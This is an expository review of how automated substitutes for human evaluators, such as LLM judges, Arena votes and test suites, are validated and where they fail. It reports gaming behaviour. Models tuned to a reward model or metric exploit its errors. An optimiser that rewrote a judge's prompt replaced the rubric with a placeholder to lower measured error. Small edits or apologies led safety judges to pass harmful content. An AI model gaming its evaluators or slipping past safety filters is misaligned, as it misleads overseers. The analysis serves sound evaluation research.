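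Self-preference is the tendency of a judge to favour its own answers. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such tendency, and the researchers concluded that they had too little data to establish the bias. The bias is difficult to isolate because a model's own answers may suit the question better, and because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

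In a recent example from *Hy-MT3*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was both one of TransRubric's two judges and one of the systems under test. Its reasoning version came first with an average of 94.1, about two points ahead of the next system. When an OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the same benchmarks under different instructions, DeepSeek came fourth, 0.6 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Self-preference or the different instructions could explain the change. DeepSeek's version without reasoning didn't lead its group under either judge.

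Panels that mix judges from different companies can dilute self-preference. If one of two judges adds two points to its own model's score, the average rises by only one. A mixed panel doesn't help with a preference that all its members share, such as one for long answers. The earlier pairing of Haiku with Flash-Lite showed that models from rival companies can make the same mistake. Mixed panels seem to be rare. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 33 papers that used LLM judges beyond English and lists only one that combined several judges.

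### Giving the judge something to check against

Some of a judge's errors can come from missing information rather than taste, and a reference answer can supply that information. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. It did so in six trials when asked to reason step by step, and in three when shown a reference solution. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked directly, but the wrong answers it was judging misled it.

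Reference answers work less well when many answers are acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compares judges shown different material. On news summaries, showing a judge the original article made its criticisms more accurate, but adding a correct human summary beside the article removed 82% of that gain. A judge shown a single reference summary may penalize any summary that differs from it, much as word-overlap metrics do.

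Giving the judge the source itself helped far more. For example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information. A judge given only this reply found no fault with it in three attempts. When the researchers also gave it the passages, the judge pointed out that one of them included a price per square foot.

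On a larger set of factual claims, three judges scored between 0.57 and 0.59 without the source and between 0.78 and 0.80 with it, where 0.5 is chance. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but paying more did not make up for a missing source. Developers don't always need to supply the whole source. In one test, judges given only the most relevant 11% of it still found 98% of the errors they found with the full text.

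A cheaper program can sometimes do the same job. Kumar and colleagues, who work for a company called Hosho, built a checker from a small model that only decides whether one statement follows from another. When given the source, it found slightly more errors than an LLM judge and raised a quarter fewer false alarms, but it performed close to chance on summaries that paraphrased their source. The researchers had recorded numerical predictions in advance, and only 32 of the 81 they tested came true. The sizes of these effects may therefore not carry over to other tasks, although all three judges benefited greatly from seeing the source.

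### Judges that gather their own evidence

A developer can't always know in advance what information a judge will need. Suppose an AI agent has to remove duplicate customers from a database and reports that it has finished. An ordinary LLM judge can read the report but can't tell from it whether any duplicates remain. An agentic judge can query the database, count the duplicates and check that no real customers are missing.

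*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes agent judging as a loop. The judge chooses a check, such as running a program, opening a file or searching for a medical guideline. It adds the result to its notes and uses them to choose another check or reach a verdict. Some judges follow a fixed list of checks, while others change their plan as they learn more. The work may also be divided between models, with one extracting the claims from a report and another verifying them. Giving several copies of a model different job titles and averaging their scores doesn't count as agent judging, because the copies don't check anything new.

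Model judges that use tools save experts some of the work of looking up facts and inspecting files. People still have to give the judge the right tools and decide which sources it may trust. Each check takes extra time and computing, and the judge can stop too early or find a web page that is wrong.

You et al. compared five agentic judges on three benchmarks and found that the extra effort brought uneven gains. Those benchmarks mainly tested whether judges could predict preferences between answers, which often requires no outside evidence. The results therefore provide little information about tasks like the database example, where a judge can't give a reliable verdict without such evidence.

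### Running the code

Evaluators can run a computer program to see what it does, which they can't do with most model outputs. An automated test supplies an input and compares the program's result with the expected one. Evaluators usually count a program as correct only if it passes every test in a collection called a test suite.

A test suite shows only how a program behaves on the chosen inputs. Suppose a model is asked for a program that finds the median of a list of numbers, and it writes one that sorts the list and returns the item just past the halfway point. This is correct for lists of odd length, so the program passes tests on [3], [1, 2, 9] and [1, 3, 5]. But the median of [1, 2, 3, 10] is 2.5, and the program returns 3. If the suite has no lists of even length, it will pass the faulty program every time. The tests also don't measure whether another programmer could read the code.

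People write most of these tests. For HumanEval, a 2021 benchmark, OpenAI's researchers wrote 164 problems by hand, with an average of about eight tests each. SWE-bench, from 2023, saves much of this work by taking real faults from open-source software and reusing the tests that the software's developers wrote when they fixed each fault.

But those developers wrote the tests for their own solution, and a different solution can be just as good. A test might check for the exact wording of an error message that wasn't in the bug report. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. They flagged 61% because the tests might reject valid solutions, and OpenAI used their reviews to select 500 better tasks. Running a suite takes little effort and gives nearly the same result each time, but people had to spend many hours judging which suites were fair.

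### Votes from volunteers

Another way to save money is to use unpaid human judges. Zheng and colleagues launched Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, in 2023. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one before the site reveals the models' names. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month. At one minute per vote, paid assessors earning $50 an hour would have cost $25,000.

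Arena still relies on human judgement, but it uses voters in place of a commissioned panel. Voters bring questions they care about, which few paid assessors can do. However, nobody selects them to represent a population, trains them or checks that they know the subject.

The Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. A program first gives every language model the same strength. It then raises a model's strength if the model won more votes than the current strengths predict, and lowers it if the model won fewer. It repeats this until the predicted and actual numbers of votes match.

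This allows comparisons between models that have never been paired in a vote. If A beats B in 75% of votes and B beats C in 75%, each gap in strength is about 1.1. The gap between A and C is then 2.2, so A should beat C 90% of the time. But this assumes that a single strength describes each model. If C is unusually good at the kind of question that A handles badly, A might win only 60% of their direct comparisons, and no set of strengths would fit all three results.

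In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's policies favoured large companies. Some developers could test many unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the best one's result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had received about 30% between them. A developer with more of this data can train its models to suit Arena's voters.

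Private testing can inflate a company's reported win rate if the company publishes only its best result. Suppose it tests 27 versions of a model, each of which would win half its votes in the long run. With 1,000 votes per version, the standard error of a win rate is 0.5/√1,000, or 1.6 percentage points. The highest of the 27 results will be about two standard errors too high on average, so the company could report a win rate of about 53% for a model whose true win rate is 50%.

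Arena's operators replied that pre-release testing was open to all developers and that they listed scores only for models the public could use. They also argued that new votes after a release would correct a lucky start. Enough new votes would correct for chance but not for tailoring, because a version chosen or trained to please Arena's voters will go on pleasing them. Arena remained a prominent ranking in 2026, but a model's place in it reflects voters' tastes more than the model's accuracy.

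The table compares the labour that each substitute saves with the labour that it still needs.

| Substitute | Work it removes | Work people still do | Main known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Reading each output | Write reference texts | Penalises paraphrase and misses small changes that reverse the meaning |
| Learned metric | Rating each new output | Supply thousands of past ratings | Less reliable on unfamiliar subjects and languages |
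| LLM judge | Reading and grading each output | Write instructions and label examples to test them | Affected by position and length, may favour its own answers, and misses errors that require absent information |
| Agentic judge | Looking up facts and inspecting results | Choose tools and trusted sources | Can use bad evidence or stop checking too early |
| Test suite | Reading and trying out each program | Specify the task, write tests and review them | Passes untested faults and can reject valid solutions |
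| Volunteer votes | Recruiting and paying a panel | Ask questions, read answers and vote | Unrepresentative voters, rewards for style, and selective testing by developers |

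## What does agreement with people prove about a substitute?

Researchers usually look for a substitute's errors by comparing its judgements with those of a human panel. If the two agree often enough, researchers then use the substitute without the panel.

In the best-known comparison, from 2023, Zheng and colleagues had six language models answer 80 two-part questions. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs. On the first part of the questions, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The researchers concluded that a strong LLM judge could match a person's preferences as well as another person could.

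GPT-4's average agreement with people would have been lower if the six models had been closely matched. They ranged from GPT-4 itself to LLaMA-13B, which was not trained to hold a conversation. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models had similar win rates and nearly 100% of the time when their win rates were far apart.

Leaving out ties helped too. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. In a separate sample of about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, ties also hid the differences between judges:

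| Judge | Agreement with voters, ties left out | Agreement with voters, ties included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87% | 64% |
| Claude | 84% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83% | 54% |

A verdict counted as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers, and the agreement calculation left out ties. GPT-3.5 gave so many that its 83% agreement covers only about half the comparisons and excludes the ones that were hardest for it to judge.

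A judge that agrees with people more than they agree with each other is also less impressive than it sounds. Suppose that each question has a majority verdict, and that each person independently gives it with probability p. Two people then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 81% when p is about 0.89. A judge that always gave the majority verdict would agree with a random person 89% of the time, so GPT-4's 85% was above the human figure of 81% but below the maximum. On the same assumptions, GPT-4 gave the majority verdict about 94% of the time, more often than a single person did. That is a real achievement, but it only shows that GPT-4 could predict what such a panel would prefer.

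When a person disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them GPT-4's verdict and asked whether it was reasonable. People said yes in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own verdict in 34%. GPT-4's arguments may have included things they had missed, or may have been persuasive but wrong.

### Professional work and twenty other datasets

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work, uses tasks from 44 occupations that take an expert seven hours on average. The finished work includes spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. Professionals from each occupation compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. A comparison took more than an hour, whereas comparing chatbot answers takes a few minutes.

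OpenAI also trained a model to make these comparisons in the professionals' place. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while they agreed with each other 71% of the time. The calculation used for GPT-4 shows a larger gap than these five points. If ties are ignored, a grader that always sided with the majority would agree with a randomly chosen professional about 82% of the time, 16 points more than OpenAI's grader did. OpenAI published the grader as a cheaper option but did not provide automated grades for all the tasks, and it still recommended human comparison.

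A judge's performance also varies widely from task to task. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared 11 models with human judgements from 20 datasets. They gave the models the human assessors' instructions where these were available. The table shows some results for GPT-4o, which was among the best. The last column shows how well a single assessor agreed with the panel's combined judgement.

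| Material judged | Measure | GPT-4o | Single assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether summaries are factually consistent | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Quality of generated recipes | Rank correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| English–German translations from 2020 | Rank correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Conversations on set topics, yes-or-no questions | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

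Someone who tested GPT-4o only on recipes would have thought it better than a person. On safety, it agreed with people less often than chance. Models often gave no usable verdict on sensitive material, and the researchers replaced missing verdicts with random ones. That pulls agreement towards chance but shouldn't push it below, so some of the disagreement was systematic.

All the models also agreed more closely with people about human-written text than about machine-written text. Evaluators mostly use LLM judges on machine-written text, so a judge's record on students' essays, for example, may overstate how well it marks chatbots' essays.

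These results are for old models. Newer ones do better on many tasks, but their performance still varies. In tests from November 2026, described below, the best model was an acceptable replacement for a human assessor on most datasets but failed completely on others.

### The same judge, two panels

An agreement figure depends on the people as much as on the judge. SummEval, a 2021 dataset, makes this easy to see because two panels, one of three experts and one of five crowdworkers, rated the same 1,600 news summaries. Each rater scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had a Qwen2.5 model score all the summaries and compared its scores with each panel's average. The ranges in the table cover the four qualities.

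| | Experts | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's correlation with the panel | 0.43 to 0.61 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| One assessor's correlation with the rest of the panel | 0.60 to 0.93 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Share of variation in ratings explained by which system wrote the summary | 18% to 34% | about 1% |

This judge would look promising to a researcher with only the expert ratings and useless to one with only the crowdworkers' ratings. Each crowdworker's ratings predicted the others' fairly well, so they weren't clicking at random. A weak judge doesn't explain the disagreement either, because the experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. When Narayanan tried six versions of the judge, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded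 0.06.

The last row of the table suggests what went wrong. Sixteen systems had each summarised the same 100 articles. The article explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, but the system that wrote the summary explained only 1%, which is about what chance alone would produce. So although the ratings were consistent, they were no use for ranking the systems.

The usual safeguards wouldn't have caught this. For coherence, the reliability of the average rating was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, so a correction for the noise ceiling would not have flagged a problem with either panel. The experts also had an advantage, since they rated the summaries twice and could see each other's first scores the second time. In the first round, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41, lower than the 0.49 for the crowdworkers, who rated once and alone. The experts'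 alpha rose to 0.71 in the second round.

Narayanan tested one family of judges on one dataset and doesn't claim to have shown that the experts were right. Bavaresco and colleagues found that, on rating scales, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts, so LLM judges don't generally side with experts. They suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up. But their experts and non-experts mostly judged different material, so the difference could come from the tasks. Narayanan's comparison avoids this problem because both panels read the same summaries, but it is much narrower. Neither result lets a researcher use a judge's agreement with crowdworkers to predict its agreement with doctors or lawyers.

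### High agreement and a wrong ranking

Even if the panel is the right one and its verdicts are correct, a judge that agrees with it 85% of the time can still rank two models in the wrong order, no matter how many outputs it grades.

Suppose 70 of every 100 outputs from model A are good, and 45 of every 100 from model B. The judge is wrong about 15 of every 100 outputs from each model. If it fails 15 good outputs from A, A's score drops from 70 to 55. If it passes 15 bad outputs from B, B's score rises from 45 to 60. B then leads by 5 points, although A is 25 points better.

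Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, work out how bad this can get. A judge's pass rate for a model is wrong by

bias = share of outputs wrongly passed − share of outputs wrongly failed

If the judge agrees with the reference standard on a share r of outputs, the two kinds of mistake add up to 1 − r. The bias is therefore largest when every mistake is of the same kind, and it can be anything from −(1 − r) to 1 − r. If the judge is as harsh as possible on one model and as generous as possible to the other, the gap between them shifts by

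2 × (1 − r)

If a judge agrees with the human standard 85% of the time on each of two models, it is sure to rank them correctly only when the true gap between them is more than 30 points. The best models often differ by only a few points. For a gap of two points, the judge would need to agree with the standard more than 99% of the time on each model to guarantee the correct ranking.

This is a worst case, because most judges make both kinds of mistake, and these partly cancel out. A judge can also be far too generous without harming the ranking, as long as it is equally generous to every model. High agreement isn't necessary for a correct ranking either. EuroExec's judge put six models in the experts' order despite frequent disagreements over single questions. But a researcher can't tell from an overall agreement rate which situation applies without counting the wrong passes and wrong failures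 separately for each model.

A judge's mistakes can favour the worse model in one realistic situation, when the judge marks answers against its own. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and 20 incorrectly. Model A answers the same 80 correctly plus 15 of the other 20, for a true score of 95. Model B answers the same 80 correctly plus 5 of the other 20, for a true score of 85. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it rejects A's 15 correct answers and accepts A's 5 mistakes, so A scores 85. It rejects B's 5 correct answers and accepts B's 15 mistakes, so B scores 95. The ranking is reversed because the better model disagrees with the judge more often.

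Real models don't fit this pattern perfectly, since a better model still misses some questions that a weaker one gets right. But Dorner and colleagues marked ten leading models of 2024 on a multiple-choice test using answers from Llama 3 70B, which was right about 79% of the time, and the resulting ranking was badly scrambled. Human labels can correct such a bias, though Dorner and colleagues prove in the same paper that a judge no more accurate than the model it marks can at best halve the number of labels needed.

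The 85% in this calculation differs slightly from GPT-4's 85% in 2023, which measured agreement with individual people. Those people made mistakes, so GPT-4 may have agreed with the correct verdicts more often than that, or less often if it shared people's biases.

### Can the judge take one person's place?

These figures don't establish how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge with an individual member of the panel. If the judge agrees with the rest of the panel about as much as that person does, it could have taken the person's place.

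The test needs at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 outputs. Suppose Ines, Karl and Mei label 100 summaries as faithful or unfaithful, and a judge does the same. The researcher first sets Ines aside and checks, for each summary, whether her label or the judge's agrees better with the labels from Karl and Mei. Ines does better on 18 summaries, the judge does better on 12, and they do equally well on the other 70. Ties count for both sides, so the judge is at least as good as Ines on 82% of summaries, and Ines is at least as good as the judge on 88%.

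On these numbers, Ines is slightly better. But the judge is much cheaper, so the test gives it an allowance, written ε. The judge beats Ines if

judge's share > Ines's share − ε

by more than chance would explain. Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 when they are trained but not expert, and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers. Here the observed difference is 0.06 in Ines's favour, with a standard error of about 0.055. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge is 0.14 inside the limit, or about 2.6 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be luck (p ≈ 0.006). With an allowance of 0.1, it is only 0.04 inside, or 0.7 standard errors, and the researcher can't rule out luck.

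The researcher then repeats the comparison with Karl set aside, and again with Mei. Three tests give the judge three chances to win by luck, so the researcher applies a standard correction that makes each win harder to get. The judge passes if it still beats at least half the panel, here two of the three people.

The size of the allowance, ε, strongly affects whether a judge passes. When Calderon and colleagues varied it, nearly every judge failed on nearly every dataset with ε below 0.05, and nearly every judge passed with ε above 0.3. They accept any value that a researcher can justify, and list how serious mistakes would be among the things to consider. But their rule of thumb gives the judge the largest allowance when it replaces experts, because experts cost the most and agree with each other the most. In medicine or law, that can mean tolerating the largest loss where mistakes do the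 most damage.

Tests of six models from 2024 on ten datasets gave mixed results. Without worked examples in their instructions, none of the models passed on a set of labels from MT-Bench, the benchmark on which GPT-4 had appeared to match people in 2023. GPT-4o agreed with the majority 68% of the time and didn't beat any of the assessors. The sample was small, with about 80 comparisons per person, so these failures are only weak evidence that the models lack the ability. On images of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape, such as whether a lesion was symmetrical, so an overall pass can hide failures on particular kinds of question.

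A judge can also do well on the test because it favours the most common rating. On SummEval, Mistral-v3, a small model, had the best average score of any judge, though its ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. The experts had given 89% of the summaries a 5 for consistency with the article, and Mistral-v3 was the only judge that gave 5s about as often. It therefore matched the experts on most summaries, even though it was not very good at finding the bad ones. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight, which would make such a judge's misses count more.

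### When nobody rates everything

In many projects, no group of people labels the same set of outputs. Crowdworkers rate a few items and leave, and some datasets don't record who rated what. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to such data. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares agreement in the mixed set with agreement among the three human labels. The judge passes if it raises disagreement (1 minus Krippendorff's alpha) by no more than 10%, with 95% confidence. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed set's alpha may fall to 0.56.

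To check whether judges that pass the test are as accurate as people, they simulated data with known correct labels. With 200 items, the test accepted 98% of the judges that were more accurate than the simulated people and less than 5% of those that were less accurate. On a set of photographs with known labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

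They then tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the standard instructions, the judges passed in 71 of 201 cases, or 35%. When each judge could use the best of up to five sets of instructions, the pass rate rose to 47%, though picking the best of several attempts makes lucky passes more likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest judge, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. Every text judge could replace a person at judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none could on a dataset about loneliness, where people agreed almost perfectly (alpha 0.90) and the best mixed panel reached only 0.61.

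The test works badly when people hardly agree. Its allowance grows with human disagreement, so in the simulations even a judge that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against relying on the test when alpha is below 0.2. Most of their datasets of human preferences between generated outputs have an alpha below 0.2, and comparing generated outputs is one of the main uses of LLM judges. Passing on those datasets means that the judge is no worse than another person from a panel whose members can barely predict each other's answers.

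Both versions of the test replace one person at a time, while a team that adopts an LLM judge usually replaces the whole panel. Two human panel members can outvote a judge that favours long answers too much, but that check disappears when the judge works alone. The tests also pool outputs from all models, so a judge could pass comfortably and still score one model too low and another too high, which can reverse their ranking. A researcher can also make any judge look good by comparing it with careless people. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report who the assessors were and how well they agreed, but acknowledge that their procedure can't prevent this.

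### Questions with several defensible answers

Some questions have more than one reasonable answer, so the judge and the panel can disagree without either being wrong, a possibility the discussion so far has ignored. For example, whether "nice work, genius" is a toxic comment depends on whether the writer was being sarcastic, and a careful reader might accept either "yes" or "no".

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how questions with more than one reasonable answer can mislead a researcher who is choosing a judge. Most studies use forced choice, in which each person must pick one answer. The alternative is to let people tick every answer they find reasonable, which the paper calls a response set. Forced choice hides how people settle unclear cases, and a judge may settle them differently.

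In a hypothetical set of 100 comments, 60 are clear and 40 could reasonably be labelled either way. When forced to choose, people give the writer the benefit of the doubt and label all 40 "not toxic". Judge A identifies the same 40 comments as ambiguous and labels the clear ones as people do, but when forced to choose, it labels the 40 "toxic", so it agrees with people on 60% of comments. Judge B mislabels 20 of the clear comments but labels the other 80 as people do, so it agrees with them on 80%. The usual test picks judge B, although judge A never gave an answer that people would have found unreasonable.

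Collecting more forced choices won't solve the problem. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal people's response sets, even if people never make mistakes, unless every combination of reasonable answers has its own option. For a yes-or-no question, adding a third option meaning "both are reasonable" is enough. In their simulations, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

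They also tested the idea on real comments, with five commercial models as judges. In their most striking result, the usual method picked a judge that performed 34% worse than the best one. The figure needs some caution because people had rated the comments by forced choice, and one of the recovered options combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". The researchers therefore had to guess how many people who chose that option would also have accepted "toxic".

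When the share was 30%, the usual method picked a judge that agreed with people on whether to block a comment only 55% of the time, while another judge agreed 84% of the time, which is the 34% loss. When the share was 20% or less, the usual method picked the best judge. With a share of zero, one of the alternatives based on response sets picked a judge that matched people's decisions only 6% of the time, against 61% for the best judge. The experiment is good evidence that unclear questions can change which judge looks best, but it can't show how often this happens, because nobody had asked these people which other answers they would accept.

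### Testing judges without people

If panelists disagree, panels differ from one another, and the questions they answer are badly designed, perhaps researchers should test judges with logic instead, as Feng and colleagues propose. A sound judge should prefer the same answer whichever comes first. And if it prefers A to B and B to C, it should not prefer C to A. A computer can check both requirements on thousands of answers without human labels.

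Inconsistent verdicts can show that a judge makes errors, whatever a human panel would decide. If a judge changes its verdict when the two answers swap places, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this on 25% of hard pairs, so at least 12.5% of its verdicts on those pairs must have been wrong.

Consistency doesn't prove that a judge is reliable, because a judge can be wrong in the same way every time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, give each of 300 answers a mark out of 100, three times over. Nine people marked the same answers.

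| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% of answers | 92.3% of answers |
| Correlation with people's average score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average overrating | 23 points | 10 points |

The people agreed with each other almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.97, so noise in their scores can't explain the judges' poor results. But the experiment is easy to criticise, because both judges were small, the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, and Tiwari measured only whether a judge repeated its own judgements, not whether its preferences were consistent with each other. Still, a strong judge can show the same weakness. Claude Opus 5.5 gave steady verdicts that agreed poorly with human votes.

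Feng and colleagues have evidence that more consistent judges tend to be more accurate. They ranked 13 judges by consistency and compared the ranking with the judges' results on two established benchmarks, finding rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.89. One benchmark, LLMBar, relies on human labels, so the researchers still needed human judgement to validate a method meant to work without it. Some of their own questions came from the other benchmark, RewardBench2, and this overlap may have raised the correlation.

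The two sets of results are compatible. The 13 judges ranged from weak to very strong, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Consistency is therefore a fair guide to which judges are better, but a much poorer guide to whether a particular judge's scores are right. Checking consistency first is still worthwhile, because it takes only some computing time and can eliminate bad judges before anyone pays a panel to test the rest.

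## What is lost when a substitute replaces people?

Checks of agreement and consistency test an automated judge on one set of outputs at one time, while a human panel is still there to expose its mistakes. Afterwards, developers tune their models to the judge's scores, users make requests that the test set didn't contain, and models develop new faults. A judge that was accurate when tested can then become inaccurate without anyone noticing.

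Teams take this risk because substitutes let them run evaluations that no human panel could. Testing a search engine, for example, requires someone to decide which documents are relevant to each query. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) cites an account of TREC, a long-running series of contests for search systems, in which six contractors needed two to four weeks to label the results for one contest. Such a contest usually covers only a few tens of queries. A language model produces labels almost instantly, as *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) points out, so developers can test more often and cover more kinds of search.

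Developers can repeat an automated test after every change, but they can rarely get the same people to judge each time. Canva, a maker of design software, uses a language model to invent documents and the searches someone might type to find them, so its developers know the right answer to each search in advance. They reuse these tests to reject bad changes early, without reading customers' private files. An LLM judge is less repeatable than a stored answer because the model's provider may alter or retire it without notice.

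*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) notes that content moderators regularly see traumatic material such as child sexual abuse, and counts relief from this work among the advantages of LLM judges. But it adds that many of these workers depend on the income, and it favors improving their working conditions over eliminating their jobs.

### Four assumptions about LLM judges

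Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed widely cited papers on LLM judges and found that researchers justify using these judges with four assumptions: language models can stand in for human judgement, are capable evaluators, allow evaluation on a larger scale, and save money. The review was selective and the paper argues a position, so it is better evidence of how the assumptions can fail than of how often they do.

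Researchers usually defend the first assumption by showing that a judge's scores correlate with human ratings in an existing dataset. But the judge and the people may have had different instructions. The assessors for SummEval, the dataset of news summaries, rated the fluency of five summaries side by side on a scale from 1 to 5. One later study had a judge rate summaries one at a time from 1 to 3, and another also used a scale from 1 to 100. A third gave its judge no definition of fluency. If such a judge correlates poorly with the assessors, the cause may be poor judgement or the difference in instructions.

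The assumption that language models are capable evaluators is also questionable. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that model judges often apply a different definition of a criterion from the one in their instructions, and that they confuse distinct qualities such as fluency and relevance. Scores on four criteria may therefore reflect little more than one general impression. A judge's explanation isn't a reliable check on this, because it can be coherent without describing what produced the verdict.

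Surface features also mislead the models that companies use to screen text for harmful content. In one study that Chehbouni and colleagues cite, small changes to harmful outputs led safety judges to classify up to 100% of them as harmless. In another, adding an apology to an unsafe request could have the same effect. Error rates should be much lower without deliberate attacks like these, but people do attack safety filters. A human reader would be unlikely to overlook the content of a request because it included an apology.

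Chehbouni and colleagues accept that LLM judges are generally cheaper than people, but they object that researchers once praised Amazon Mechanical Turk for the same reason, and the quality of its data later declined despite attention checks and screening. They also mention effects that don't appear in a research budget, such as crowdworkers' lost income and the energy and water that large models use. The analogy with Mechanical Turk is limited because a language model doesn't have a worker's reasons to rush, but it does show that researchers need to recheck a cheap source of judgements after they adopt it.

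The assumption about scale causes the most trouble. Because LLM judges are fast, developers have begun to use them for training as well as testing. One family of models may generate the training examples, reward the new model for good answers and grade the result. A high score may then mean only that the new model has learned to produce answers that its judge rates highly.

### Scores that developers optimise

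A metric can lose much of its value even if nobody changes it. Suppose a translation system writes 100 versions of each sentence, scores them all with a metric and outputs the version with the highest score. Each score is the version's true quality plus an error:

score = quality + error

If translation quality and the metric's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, the metric's correlation with quality across ordinary translations is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Many researchers would find that acceptable.

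The winning version scores highest partly because it is better and partly because the metric's error favours it. On average, it scores about 3.5 points higher than a version picked at random. Since quality and error vary equally, only half of this advantage is likely to come from quality, so the winner is about 1.8 points better than a random version. Suppose a rival system writes only one version of each sentence, but its versions are on average 2.5 points better than the first system's random ones. The first system still scores about 1 point higher on the metric, although the rival's translations are about 0.7 points better.

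Choosing by the metric still improved the first system, so it is a sensible way to build a translator, but it makes the metric a poor way to compare that translator with others.

Optimisation can also find errors that are too rare to show up in a validation study. Suppose one output in 1,000 contains a phrase that a judge greatly overrates. A panel that checks 100 random outputs has a 90% chance of missing the phrase. A program that generates 5,000 outputs and keeps the one the judge scores highest has a 99% chance of finding it. The score can then keep rising while real quality falls.

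When developers train a language model with a reward model, a program that predicts what people would prefer, they adjust the language model so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings. These adjustments can favour whatever the reward model overrates, as well as what people like. The human preferences used to build the reward model came from earlier outputs, so they contain little information about tendencies the language model has developed since.

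In an early example from the 2000s, researchers tuned summarisers to ROUGE, a metric based on word overlap with human summaries. Within a 100-word limit, a system could raise its score by packing in words that human summaries were likely to contain, with no penalty for disconnected sentences.

At the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), automatic scores ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that when professional annotators judged the translations, the system did considerably worse than the top-rated ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall and was among the winners in 14 language pairs.

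When they published the preliminary automatic ranking, the organisers, Kocmi and colleagues, warned that it might favour systems that generate several translations and use a metric to choose between them. The result fits that warning, but comparing the two rankings can't show how much of the difference came from tuning. The metrics may also have given higher scores to the system's style. They weren't entirely wrong about its quality, because human evaluators put Shy-hunyuan-MT in the winning group for ten language pairs among systems whose developers had accepted limits on how they were built.

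WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate every system in that year's contest, except obviously bad outliers, instead of first using automatic scores to eliminate the weaker ones. If a metric wrongly eliminates a good translation system, human evaluators never see its output and can't correct the mistake.

Optimising an LLM judge can even stop it from producing ratings. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a program that repeatedly rewrote an LLM judge's instructions to bring its ratings of computer code closer to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. With nothing to grade against, the judge produced text without any ratings, and the surrounding software filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. This lowered the average error from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the program selected the empty rubric as the best version.

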